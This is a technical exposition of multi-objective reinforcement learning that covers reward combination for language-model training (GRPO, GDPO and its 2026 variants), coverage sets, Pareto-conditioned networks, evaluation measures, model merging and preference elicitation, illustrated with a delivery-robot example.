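Giving the length reward only for correct answers was more effective. The possible reward vectors are (1, 1) for a short correct answer, (1, 0) for a long correct one and (0, 0) for any wrong one. Each vector dominates the next, so any positive weights rank them in the same order. The conditional reward therefore puts correctness before length when scoring each answer, and the weights affect only how strongly training favours brevity among correct answers. With this change, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased overlong answers.

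The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME show the trade-off:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Neither GDPO model dominates the other, and at least one of them dominates each of the other three models. The conditional reward raises accuracy by 4.6 points but also raises the share of overlong answers by 12.1 points. A developer who pays for every token might reasonably choose the ordinary reward, and one who needs correct proofs might choose the conditional one. Producing both models took two training runs. A network that takes the desired reward weights as an input is meant to avoid this repeated training.

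The rise in overlong answers makes sense, because a wrong answer no longer gets any reward for being short, and the model gets many AIME problems wrong. The gain in accuracy is less certain. The 2024 exam has 30 problems, so 4.6 points is about one and a half problems. Liu and colleagues averaged over 16 answers to each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

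They also used a conditional length reward to train a model to write code, and then added a third reward for programs that run without errors. On one set of programming contests, GDPO with the third reward reduced the share of faulty programs from 13.2% to 2.5%. The average share of tests passed barely changed, while the share of overlong answers rose from 14.3% to 15.8%.

The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) also support conditional rewards, though only weakly. Four variants of GDPO, the first with five separate rewards, failed to beat a simpler baseline. *What Broke & Why* concludes that side rewards should depend on correctness instead of competing with it on equal terms. But one run ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the failures may be due as much to the implementation as to the method.

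### Changing the balance during training

When a reward is near its maximum, its few remaining failures can still strongly influence GDPO. Several methods from 2026 try to correct this by changing the reward weights during training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of each reward as it approaches its maximum. For each batch, they calculate how far the average reward has moved from its minimum to its maximum, as a fraction $s_i$, and replace the weight $w_i$ with

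$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i\,(1 - s_i)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment and is not the discount factor. If the whole batch resembled the group of 16 answers above, $s$ would be 15/16 for length and 1/2 for correctness. With $\gamma = 1$, the value for the correct but overlong answer would rise from −2.8 to 0.25, so training would make that answer more likely instead of less. Suppose two rewards disagree about an answer, and the one closer to its maximum initially outweighs the other. Wang and colleagues prove that the sign of the answer's value then flips at a single value of $\gamma$, which is about 0.65 in this example.

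In mathematical reasoning, their method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. Each configuration in the main comparisons was trained only once. They acknowledge that nothing in the method protects a reward once the model has learned it, and that a reward below its maximum can't necessarily be improved. If a model can solve only a third of the problems, the method will keep a high weight on correctness however long training continues. The method also seems a poor fit for objectives such as safety, where the last few failures may matter most. When 95% of answers are safe and $\gamma = 1$, it would cut the weight on safety to a twentieth of what the developer chose.

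*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets each reward's weight by how much that reward still varies across the batch. It measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a reward of 0 or 1, if a fraction $p$ of answers earn the 1, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 3 when 10% succeed and 0.33 when 90% do. Unlike GDPO, this weighting treats a rare success very differently from a rare failure.

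He and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without it. One reward is almost at its maximum and varies randomly by 0.03, while a second is just starting to score one good answer 0.04 higher than the rest. GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of zero and ranks an answer that was merely lucky on the first reward first. GDPO has a related problem, because it magnifies small random differences until they are as large as real ones.

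Format is not always the easier reward to learn. In their tool-calling experiments, the model learned correctness within about 30 steps and only then began to learn the format. A developer who assumes in advance which reward is easier could therefore make the wrong one conditional. Adding their weights raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in all four settings they tested.

*DVAO* (2026) takes a similar approach within each group, giving more weight to rewards that vary more. This counteracts GDPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes each point of those rewards count for less.

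Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward and change only what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a single reward with a large range can determine the size of every update. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance. They replace the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale:

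$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l,m}\rho_{lm}}}$$

Here $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group. A small constant is also added to the denominator so that it is never zero.

This leaves GRPO's order of answers within each group unchanged, including ties. It doesn't fix the two-answer example either. Totals of 0 and 2 give −0.5 and 0.5, the same as totals of 0 and 1, because the two rewards rise together and the denominator doubles. Yet in coding tests, the method had a higher average pass rate than both GRPO and GDPO at all four model sizes. For the largest model, it averaged 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. The collapse may not be what limits performance, since this method keeps it and still beat GDPO, which was designed to remove it.

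Comparisons by other teams also make GDPO's advantage look smaller. Hu et al. found that GRPO's and GDPO's average pass rates differed by at most 0.2 points for three of the four model sizes. He et al. found GDPO 1.3 points better than GRPO on tool calling with a small model and 0.7 points worse with a larger one. Both teams were promoting their own methods, so they had less reason to tune GDPO carefully, but their results suggest its benefits depend on the task and the model.

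### Rewards that pull in opposite directions

Changing the weights doesn't remove conflicts between rewards. Each reward has its own gradient, and the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of those gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are $\mathbf{g}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{g}_2 = (-2, 1)$. At equal weights, the combined direction is $(-1, 1)$. A small step in that direction raises the second reward, because $\mathbf{g}_2 \cdot (-1, 1) = 3$, but lowers the first, because $\mathbf{g}_1 \cdot (-1, 1) = -1$, even though the first has half the weight.

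One remedy removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The gradients become $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their sum, $(0.2, 1.4)$, improves both objectives. But on the Pareto front, no step can improve both at once. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, removing the conflict leaves a step of zero. Training stops at the first such point it reaches, so the starting model and the path of training determine the trade-off. Choosing another point on the front requires accepting a loss on one objective.

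Methods of this kind also need extra passes through the network to compute a separate gradient for each reward, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. He et al. included one in their tool-calling tests, and their own weights did slightly better in all four settings without the extra passes. The smallest difference was 0.1 percentage points, so the saving in computation is a better argument for their method than the gain in accuracy.

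Examining the answers instead of the gradients handles conflict with less computation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a separate team mainly at Alibaba, point out in *GD²PO* that opposing advantages still cancel out when GDPO adds them. Their stricter filter ignores any answer that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. A softer version divides the size of the summed advantage by the sum of the sizes of its parts, and ignores the answer if the ratio is too low. Prompts that keep few answers after filtering also get smaller updates. The team reports better results than GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on balancing helpfulness with safety.

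The strict filter can discard the best answer. If the robot's five policies form a group, they average 6 deliveries and a safety score of 6.1. B is two deliveries above average but 0.1 below on safety, so the filter drops it. It also drops A, C and D, leaving only E, which is below average on both. Training can then make E less likely but does not directly make B more likely. The softer filter, with a required ratio of 0.5, would keep B.

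*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in tool calling with two rewards, 23% of the answers this kind of filter discarded matched the reference solution exactly. The filter's decision on an answer also depended on the other answers in its group. Enlarging the group from 4 to 64 answers changed the decision on the same answer in 16% of cases with two rewards and 27% with three.

Their method keeps the filter but adds comparisons between pairs of answers. Whenever one answer dominates another and the filter has dropped at least one of the two, an extra term in the training objective raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In the robot's group, B and C both dominate E, so training would favour both over E. These comparisons don't depend on the rest of the group, and 88% of the discarded answers in the two-reward setting were in at least one. They don't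 favour B or C over the other, since neither dominates. Xu and colleagues report consistent improvements over GRPO, GDPO and the filter alone, on one benchmark with two small models.

### Different results from the same settings

Two training runs with the same settings can produce different models if their random seeds differ. The seed is the number that determines the order of the data and the model's random choices. With several rewards, the runs can differ in their trade-offs even when their combined scores agree. At a weight of 3/8 on deliveries, the robot's policies B and D tie at 6.75. Suppose three of five training runs end with B and two with D. The combined score would be the same in all five runs, but three would make 8 deliveries and two would make 3. No run would match the averages of 6 deliveries and a safety score of 7.2.

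Researchers can reveal such differences by reporting each objective for each run, but few of the 2026 comparisons do. Liu and colleagues plotted the median and the middle half of five tool-calling runs for each reward. GDPO ended higher than GRPO on both rewards, but the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more between runs. Some runs failed to converge without the final rescaling across the batch. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of their models, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues used two or three seeds in a smaller, controlled comparison. Many of the reported differences between methods are only a point or two, so single runs are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

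### When the agent learns values instead

GRPO changes the policy directly. Much of multi-objective reinforcement learning uses value-based methods, in which the agent estimates how good each action is and then picks the best. In a common version, Q-learning with vectors, the agent stores an estimate $\mathbf{Q}(s, a)$ of the total rewards that follow action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it adjusts the estimate by

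$$\mathbf{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, and $a^*$ is the action there with the highest utility.

This can fail when very different vectors have the same utility, a problem that Peter Vamplew and co-authors call value function interference. Suppose a robot's utility is the lower of its two scores. It can take a route that scores (4, 4), or drive to a depot where it must choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both choices at the depot have a utility of zero. If the robot breaks the tie at random while learning, its estimate for driving to the depot settles near the average, (5, 5), which appears to have a utility of 5. It therefore drives to the depot instead of taking the route with a utility of 4, and gets a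 utility of zero on every run. Always breaking ties the same way solves this case, but it doesn't help when the two utilities are only nearly equal, because small errors in the estimates can keep changing which action looks best.

Randomness in the environment causes a different failure when the user cares about averages. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot gets an easy shift, worth (5, 10), or a hard one, where it can choose between (8, 5) and (4, 8). The manager wants as many deliveries as possible with an average safety score of at least 7. The robot should choose (8, 5) on hard shifts, for an average of 6.5 deliveries and a safety score of 7.5. But an agent that applies the minimum of 7 to its estimates for the hard shift alone rejects (8, 5) and chooses (4, 8). It averages only 4.5 deliveries, because it ignores the safety score it would have earned on an easy shift.

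Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, a thesis that Vamplew co-supervised, tested remedies on a small task called Space Traders. Redesigning the rewards helped, but not in more general tasks. Giving the agent statistics about its results across all runs also helped, though it still didn't always find the best policy. Making the agent commit to a whole course of action in advance guarantees the right result but becomes impractical as tasks grow, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Space Traders has nine deterministic policies, from three actions in each of two states, and a task with twenty such states would have about 3.5 billion.

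Ding also found that noisy estimates were a large part of the problem. With a constant learning rate, each new outcome keeps shifting the estimate, so it never settles. If an action succeeds 90% of the time and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points. If the required success rate is 85%, the agent would regularly reject this action even though it meets the requirement. A weighted sum would suffer less, because a small error in an estimate changes the score only slightly, while the same error can move the estimate across a threshold and change which action the agent chooses.

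GRPO avoids these failures because it scores complete answers without estimating the value of partial ones. A constraint on an average still needs an extra mechanism, such as the adjustable multiplier in Safe RLHF, because you can't tell from a single answer whether the average is acceptable.

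## Training a set of policies, or one policy with adjustable weights

An engineer who fixes the weights before training usually has to train again when priorities change. She can instead train a set of policies that covers many trade-offs, or one network that takes the desired trade-off as an input, and let the user choose the trade-off once the results are known.

Postponing the choice of weights can help even when the final reward is known in advance. Teoh and colleagues trained simulated hopping robots in randomly varied conditions, such as slippery floors. Some agents learned from one fixed combination of speed, energy use and staying upright, while others learned a range of trade-offs. In six test environments, the best policies from several of the multi-objective agents beat the fixed-reward agent by large margins on its own reward. Leaning forward is fast on a good floor but dangerous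 on a slippery one, where a policy that gives more weight to height does better. The fixed-reward agent got as many attempts as the others, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Someone still has to test the policies in each environment to find the best one.

### Solving for one weight vector at a time

The obvious way to build a set of policies is to train one for each point on a grid of weights. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 43,758 for nine. Many of these runs would be redundant, because neighbouring weights often select the same policy. For the delivery robot, 11 runs would find only three policies, A, B and D.

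An outer loop runs an ordinary single-reward algorithm for one weight vector, adds the resulting policy to a set, and uses the set to decide which weights to try next. The only candidates it needs to consider are the extremes, which give all the weight to one objective, and the corner weights, where the best policy in the set changes. Between two neighbouring candidates, one policy in the set is best, so the set's score is linear in the weights. The best achievable score is convex, so the gap between it and the set's score is also convex and is therefore largest at one end of the interval.

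For the robot, training on deliveries alone gives A, and training on safety alone gives D. They tie at a weight of 0.5 on deliveries, where both score 6. Training at that weight finds B, which scores 7. The new corners are at 3/8, where B ties with D, and 2/3, where B ties with A. Training at those weights finds nothing better, so the loop stops after five runs with a convex coverage set of A, B and D, without finding C.

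When there isn't time to test every corner, an older method, optimistic linear support, picks the one where the gain could be largest. After the robot's first two runs, the best scores at the extremes are 9 and 10. The best score is a convex function of the weight, so at 0.5 it is at most 9.5. The best score found there so far is 6, so the possible gain is 3.5, although the actual gain is 1.

Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, pick the corner with the largest gain they can guarantee. They calculate it by generalised policy improvement, which builds a new policy from the known ones without further training. In each state $s$, the new policy takes the action

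$$\pi^{\mathrm{GPI}}(s;\mathbf{w}) \in \arg\max_a\ \max_{\pi \in K}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $K$ is the set of known policies, and $\mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the vector of total rewards from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$. If these values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every policy in $K$ for any choice of weights.

It can also do better by switching between policies. Suppose the robot spends the morning on empty roads and the afternoon near a school. A earns (7, 1) in the morning and (3, 1) in the afternoon, while D earns (2, 4) and then (1, 5). At equal weights, A is better in the morning, by 4 to 3, and D is better in the afternoon, by 3 to 2. Driving like A until noon and like D afterwards earns (8, 6), the same as B. The guaranteed gain at 0.5 is therefore 1, and the engineers get it before training anything new.

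If each training run finds the best policy for its weights, the loop finds a convex coverage set in a finite number of rounds. If each run only comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the finished set still contains a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every choice of weights. Alegre and colleagues tested their rule on the submarine-and-treasure task with only 4,000 learning steps per round. The rule quickly reduced the largest loss over all weights to nearly zero. Training on random weights gave results that varied widely between runs. A method based on optimistic linear support ended with a worse set, because it kept adding partly trained policies and then incorrectly estimated which weights needed more training.

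They also limit the loss at weights $\mathbf{w}$ that training never covered:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(r_{\max}\,\min_i \lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_i\rVert + \delta\Big)$$

The $\mathbf{w}_i$ are the weights the agent trained on, $r_{\max}$ is the length of the longest reward vector, and $\delta$ is the largest amount by which a stored policy falls short of the best for its own weights. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of length at most 1, perfect stored policies and the nearest training weights 0.1 away, the loss is at most 20. This limit is informative if rewards are never negative, since the total can then be as high as 100 but no higher. But if $\delta$ is 0.5, the limit rises to 120, which is more than the agent could lose anyway.

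### Asking for a result instead of a weight

A Pareto-conditioned network takes the desired total rewards as an input. The robot's manager could ask directly for 5 deliveries and a safety score of 7.5 and get policy C. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) train such a network by supervised learning, that is, from examples with known answers.

The agent begins by acting at random and recording each run. After a run, the algorithm turns each step into a training example for the network. The input is the state, the number of steps left and the rewards the agent went on to collect, and the correct output is the action it took. To find better results, the algorithm picks an undominated result from its records, raises its value on one objective slightly, and runs the network with that as the target. During the run, it subtracts each reward from the target. If the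 robot is aiming for (5, 7.5) and has earned (2, 3), the remaining target is (3, 4.5). The new run joins the records, and the algorithm discards runs that are far from the front or too similar to others.

The submarine task has ten results on its front. A baseline that trained a separate policy for each weighting found only the two extremes. The network found all ten in its best run, but it may not do so every time. Over five runs, the largest distance from the front averaged 0.039, with a standard deviation of 0.087. These figures would result if four runs found all ten and one left a gap of about 0.2.

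Reymond and colleagues also built a grid world with two to nine objectives. The baseline needed exponentially more policies as objectives were added, and running it became impractical with more than five. The single network still worked, but it probably left gaps in the front. With up to four objectives, an evolutionary method matched or beat the network on the largest distance from the front, although the network generally did better on the average distance.

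The method assumes that an action that led to a result once will do so again. If a shortcut is clear on one day in ten, the records will contain some excellent runs that used it, and the network will learn to take it whenever someone asks for an excellent result, even though this will fail on the other nine days. A user can also ask for something impossible, such as 10 deliveries with a safety score of 9. Reymond and colleagues rely on the network only for targets slightly beyond its records, and a target far outside them could produce almost any behaviour.

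### Measuring a set by hypervolume and expected utility

Researchers most often compare sets of policies by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all the value vectors that some policy in the set matches or dominates, down to a chosen reference point. The robot's four undominated policies cover an area of 64 measured from (0, 0), and removing C reduces it to 61.

Expected utility is the average, over possible users, of the best score that the set $K$ offers each of them:

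$$EU(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\pi \in K}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}\Big]$$

If all weights are equally likely, the robot's expected utility is about 7.90 with or without C, because C is never the best choice under a weighted sum. Finding C therefore improves an algorithm's hypervolume but not its expected utility.

Expected utility depends on assumptions about users. C would raise it if the average included utility functions like that of the manager who wants a safety score of at least 7. Hypervolume avoids these assumptions but depends on the reference point. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, the reference point is the lowest result on each objective across all methods and runs. The same rule would give (3, 2) for the robot's policies. A and D would then add no area, because each has the lowest score on one objective.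 Dropping both would leave hypervolume at 23 but lower expected utility from 7.90 to 7.25.

Teoh and colleagues criticise hypervolume for favouring objectives with larger numbers. Changing units can't reverse a comparison between two sets, since it multiplies both areas by the same factor, but differences in units do make areas from different tasks hard to average. Their alternative rescales each objective so that the true front runs from 0 to 1, then divides a set's hypervolume by that of the true front. It still gives no credit for including the policies at the extremes, so a set containing only B and C would get a perfect score of 1.

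Teoh and colleagues tested each method on a range of trade-offs in varied environments. The model-free version of the outer loop by Alegre and colleagues did best both on landing a spacecraft and on levels of a Super Mario game, but it scored only 0.66 on the first and 0.07 on the second. A set of policies that covers the trade-offs well in one environment may cover them badly in another. Storing a set can also take too much memory. Teoh and colleagues left two methods out of the Mario test because they didn't have enough memory to keep a population of image-processing networks.

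### One network that takes the weights as an input

A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the state and the desired weights as inputs. The algorithm draws random weights at the start of each training run, and the network acts according to them. If the algorithm stores whole reward vectors, it can rescore old runs under new weights, so experience from one trade-off helps with the others. Versions from around 2019 mostly used weighted sums, which tend to select the corners of the Pareto front.

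The 2026 paper on Pareto coverage sets instead uses a smooth version of the Chebyshev distance from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$. Its utility function is

$$u(\mathbf{V},\mathbf{w}) = -\tau \ln \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - V_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

When $\tau$ is close to zero, only the largest weighted shortfall matters. With a larger $\tau$, the smaller shortfalls count too, which can change which policy is best. For the robot, with weights of 0.2 on deliveries and 0.8 on safety, C has the smaller smoothed distance at $\tau = 0.1$ (1.21, compared with 1.40 for D). At $\tau = 1$, D has the smaller distance (1.62, compared with 1.80 for C).

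The paper proves three results for tasks with finitely many states and actions in which the policy may be random. Each set of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, every vector on the front is best for some weights, and the best vector moves continuously as the weights change. For example, if the robot can mix its policies and $\tau$ is close to zero, raising the weight on deliveries from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the best average from (5.06, 7.76) to (5.92, 7.25). Both averages come from mixing B and D, whereas a weighted sum would select D at either weight.

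CMDPI, the paper's algorithm, reaches the best vector through a series of weighted sums. In each round, it measures the current average results and calculates temporary weights, giving an objective more weight as its weighted shortfall grows. It then makes an ordinary update with those weights, and a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the previous one. Language-model training uses a fixed reference policy, but here the reference moves with each update, so the penalty slows the change without affecting the final result. After $k$ rounds, the remaining loss of utility is at most a constant divided by $k$.

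These proofs don't cover neural networks, which the paper tests on eight tasks with discrete actions and two to six rewards. Each of six methods trained for 2 million steps, with eight runs per task. CMDPI had the best average rank by hypervolume, at 1.75, followed by a simpler version of the same approach at 3.00. Its lead by expected utility was much smaller, 3.12 to 3.38, and well within the margin of error. On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a simulated robot's joints, the researchers tested only the simpler version, because the full update is hard to run stably.

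The two measures sometimes ranked the same networks differently. In a task with a trade-off between fish and wood, CMDPI had nearly three times the hypervolume of a network trained on weighted sums, but lower expected utility (76.5 compared with 91.6). On the spacecraft task, it again had higher hypervolume but lower expected utility (−8.6 compared with 12.1). A developer who expects users to set ordinary weights would choose the weighted-sum network in both cases.

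CMDPI also left gaps. On one version of the submarine task, a method that stores separate policies covered about twice as much hypervolume as CMDPI, although CMDPI did better on another version. Three of the other networks scored a perfect zero there for the spacing between neighbouring results, apparently because they gave the same result whatever the weights. A good spacing score is therefore informative only if the set also covers the front.

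None of these measures shows whether users get the trade-off they ask for. The tests run the network with many weights and score the results as a collection. Suppose the robot's network followed A when asked for a weight of 0.1 on deliveries, and D when asked for 0.9. The collection would still contain both policies, so hypervolume and expected utility would be unchanged. But a user who asked for 0.1 would get a policy that scores 2.8 by her weights instead of one that scores 8.4. Scoring each result with the weights that produced it would reveal the error.

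### Combining language models trained on different rewards

Each training run of a large language model is expensive, so developers want to cover many trade-offs with few runs. One approach is to train a model on each reward and combine the models when generating text. It has a clear mathematical justification. Suppose two models are the penalised optima for rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. Then

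$$\pi_1(y)^{w}\,\pi_2(y)^{1-w} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r_1(y) + (1-w)\,r_2(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Rescaled to add up to 1, these products are exactly the probabilities that training on the weighted sum would have given. In the example, A to D are again four responses that are equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta = 1$. Combining a deliveries model and a safety model at $w = 0.6$ makes B the most likely response, with averages of 7.8 deliveries and a safety score of 5.2. A weighted average of the two models' probabilities would be worse, producing A 53% of the time and D 31%, with averages of 7.3 deliveries and a safety score of 5.0.

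The formula applies to whole responses, but models generate one token at a time. Suppose both models begin with "Yes" 60% of the time and "First" 40%. After "Yes", one nearly always gives a full answer and the other nearly always gives a warning, while after "First" they continue identically. Multiplying the probabilities of whole responses would strongly favour "First", because only responses that begin that way are likely under both models. If the probabilities are multiplied one token at a time, with equal weights, the combined model still begins with "Yes" 60% of the time, and the continuations likely under one model are then unlikely under the other.

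Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, warn that combining models' final predictions makes text incoherent. Combining predictions also requires running every model for every token. Their position paper reports no measurements and promotes their own method, which combines the models' internal representations. They concede that the combined model still performs worse than models trained by more conventional methods.

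A small $\beta$ also makes the combination depend on probabilities that are too small for the models to learn. With $\beta = 0.1$, the deliveries model should give B about two billionths of A's probability, and the safety model should give B about a ten-trillionth of D's. At equal weights, the combination should still choose B almost every time, but only if both probabilities are accurate, and neither model produces B often enough in training to learn them.

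Averaging parameters is cheaper to run. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, trains a model on each reward and then averages the models' parameters with the user's weights:

$$\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\theta_i$$

With nine rewards, this takes nine training runs instead of the tens of thousands a grid would need, and the result takes no more compute to run than a single model. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, describes it as a surprisingly good approximation of the Pareto front.

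Averaging parameters may work partly because it can approximate multiplying probabilities. The two would match exactly if the models' scores for each token, before conversion into probabilities, were linear in the parameters. This is roughly true for small changes from a shared starting model, but it can fail badly for large ones. In a toy network whose output is the product of two parameters, the settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give 6, while their average gives 0. Kong and colleagues expect averaging to work when objectives rise together and to work poorly when they compete, which is when users most need a choice.

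Developers can also give one language model the reward weights as an input and vary them during training. Paunova describes a related method, Rewards-in-Context, that puts the desired reward levels in the prompt and trains the model on examples labelled with the rewards they earned. This method resembles a Pareto-conditioned network and probably has the same difficulty with impossible requests. For example, a prompt that asks for the highest scores on both detail and brevity may be unlike anything in the training data.

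Even a model that gives the best response for every weight can surprise its users. Suppose the four-response model at $\beta = 1$ has a slider for the weight on deliveries, with settings at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Average safety at these settings would be 8.6, 7.9, 6.2, 3.8 and 2.5. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 would reduce average safety by more than three times as much as moving from 0 to 0.25. Developers could label the settings with measured results instead of weights, but they would have to retest every setting whenever the model changed.

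## Finding out which trade-off people want

A network that takes weights as an input is useful only if someone can supply the weights. Few people can say how many deliveries a point of safety is worth to them, but most can choose between two results. Researchers therefore try to infer people's trade-offs from their behavior and their answers to simple questions. The task is harder when one system has to serve many people who disagree.

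### What one choice reveals

If a manager picks B from the delivery robot's policies and her utility is a weighted sum, her weight on deliveries must be between 3/8 and 2/3. Asking her to compare A and D would narrow this range. They tie at a weight of 0.5, so her weight is between 0.5 and 2/3 if she prefers A, and between 3/8 and 0.5 if she prefers D. The engineers would learn nothing from some other comparisons. For example, D and E tie at 0.75, which is above the range, so anyone who picked B must prefer D to E.

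The extra precision makes no difference while the robot has only these five policies, because B is best for the manager either way. It matters if the options change. Suppose the engineers develop a policy with 9 deliveries and a safety score of 4.5, which beats B only at weights above 0.6. If the manager preferred D to A, the engineers already know that she should keep B, but if she preferred A, they need to ask her another question.

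These inferences fail if her utility isn't a weighted sum, for example if she picks C because she wants a safety score of at least 7.

### Inferring weights from demonstrations

Engineers can also watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains examples of an expert's behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly and so generalises less well to new situations.

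If the separate rewards are known, only the weights are missing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to look for weights whose best policy earns the same average totals as the expert. The problem has many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 excludes that solution, but if the expert follows B, every weight between 3/8 and 2/3 still fits.

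People are also inconsistent, so some methods look for the weights that make the observed behaviour most likely. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) does this with a preference-conditioned policy, comparing the person's actions with those the network would take under different weights. It assumes that the person's preferences are a weighted sum and stay constant. A simple version for the robot supposes that the manager follows each policy with probability

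$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}}{\beta}\right)$$

where a larger $\beta$ now means less consistent behaviour. Suppose she controls the robot for five shifts, choosing among A to D, and drives like B on four of them and like A on one. With $\beta = 1$, the most likely weight on deliveries is about 0.63, which selects B. With $\beta = 2$, it is about 0.73, which selects A. If she is less consistent, it takes a stronger preference for deliveries to explain why she never drove like C or D. The engineers' assumption about her consistency therefore decides which policy she gets. If she had driven like C on every shift, the method with $\beta = 1$ would report a weight of about 0.31 and give her D.

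Users may also state their priorities in words. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) treats an opening request such as "cheap and clean hotel" as a ranking of the user's most important objectives. A ranking contains less information than a weight. Someone who asks the robot to be "safe and quick" might put any weight below 0.5 on deliveries, which rules out A but leaves B and D. Which policies remain also depends on the units used for each objective, as with any weighted sum.

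### Choosing which questions to ask

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, developed a method that doesn't assume a weighted sum. It represents the user's utility by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for the utility of every value vector. The model treats similar value vectors as having similar utilities, so an answer about B also provides information about a policy with 7.9 deliveries. Users make mistakes, so the model adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each utility. The probability that a user prefers $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{v}_2$ is then

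$$P(\mathbf{v}_1 \succ \mathbf{v}_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(\mathbf{v}_1)-u(\mathbf{v}_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given number. After each answer, the algorithm updates its estimates and shows the policy with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. This favours policies that look good or whose utility is still very uncertain.

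The researchers also use the fact that more of each objective is better. They start with a model in which utility rises equally with every objective, and drop this assumption after the user has given a few answers. They add comparisons that the user never sees, in which each policy beats an imaginary one with the worst value on every objective and loses to the ideal point, which has the best value on all of them. Both additions helped in simulations, but keeping the equal-weights assumption throughout eventually made the results worse than never using it.

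In other simulations, with five objectives, the researchers compared several kinds of question. The simplest asks the user to compare the current favourite with one new option. Others ask her to rank the new option among all those seen so far, or to sort the options into groups. Ranking and grouping led to better choices than pairwise comparisons, especially when the answers were noisy. Each simulated user's utility was a sum of curves, one per objective. Such a curve can rise steeply near a threshold, but no simulated user cared only about the lower of two scores.

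The advantage mostly disappeared with real people. Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses from online workers who chose between job offers that differed in salary, days at home and length of probation. In one minute, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 of the other kinds, and all the methods reached similar utility. Most participants preferred ranking, although they more often felt that the algorithm understood them when it asked pairwise questions. Participants acted out preferences from a written description, so the study tested how well they could use the system, not whether it could discover their own preferences.

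A trial with the city of Amsterdam used real preferences. The researchers simulated 256 settings for the traffic lights in a busy area and scored them on 11 objectives, such as delays and queues in different directions. Of the 256 settings, 75 were undominated. Two traffic experts searched these 75 with both kinds of question. They needed 20 and 22 pairwise questions but only 12 and 8 rankings, and both preferred ranking. They chose the same setting when they used rankings but different settings when they used pairwise questions, so at least one expert's final choice changed with the form of the question. Two people can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to check an inferred preference with more than one kind of question.

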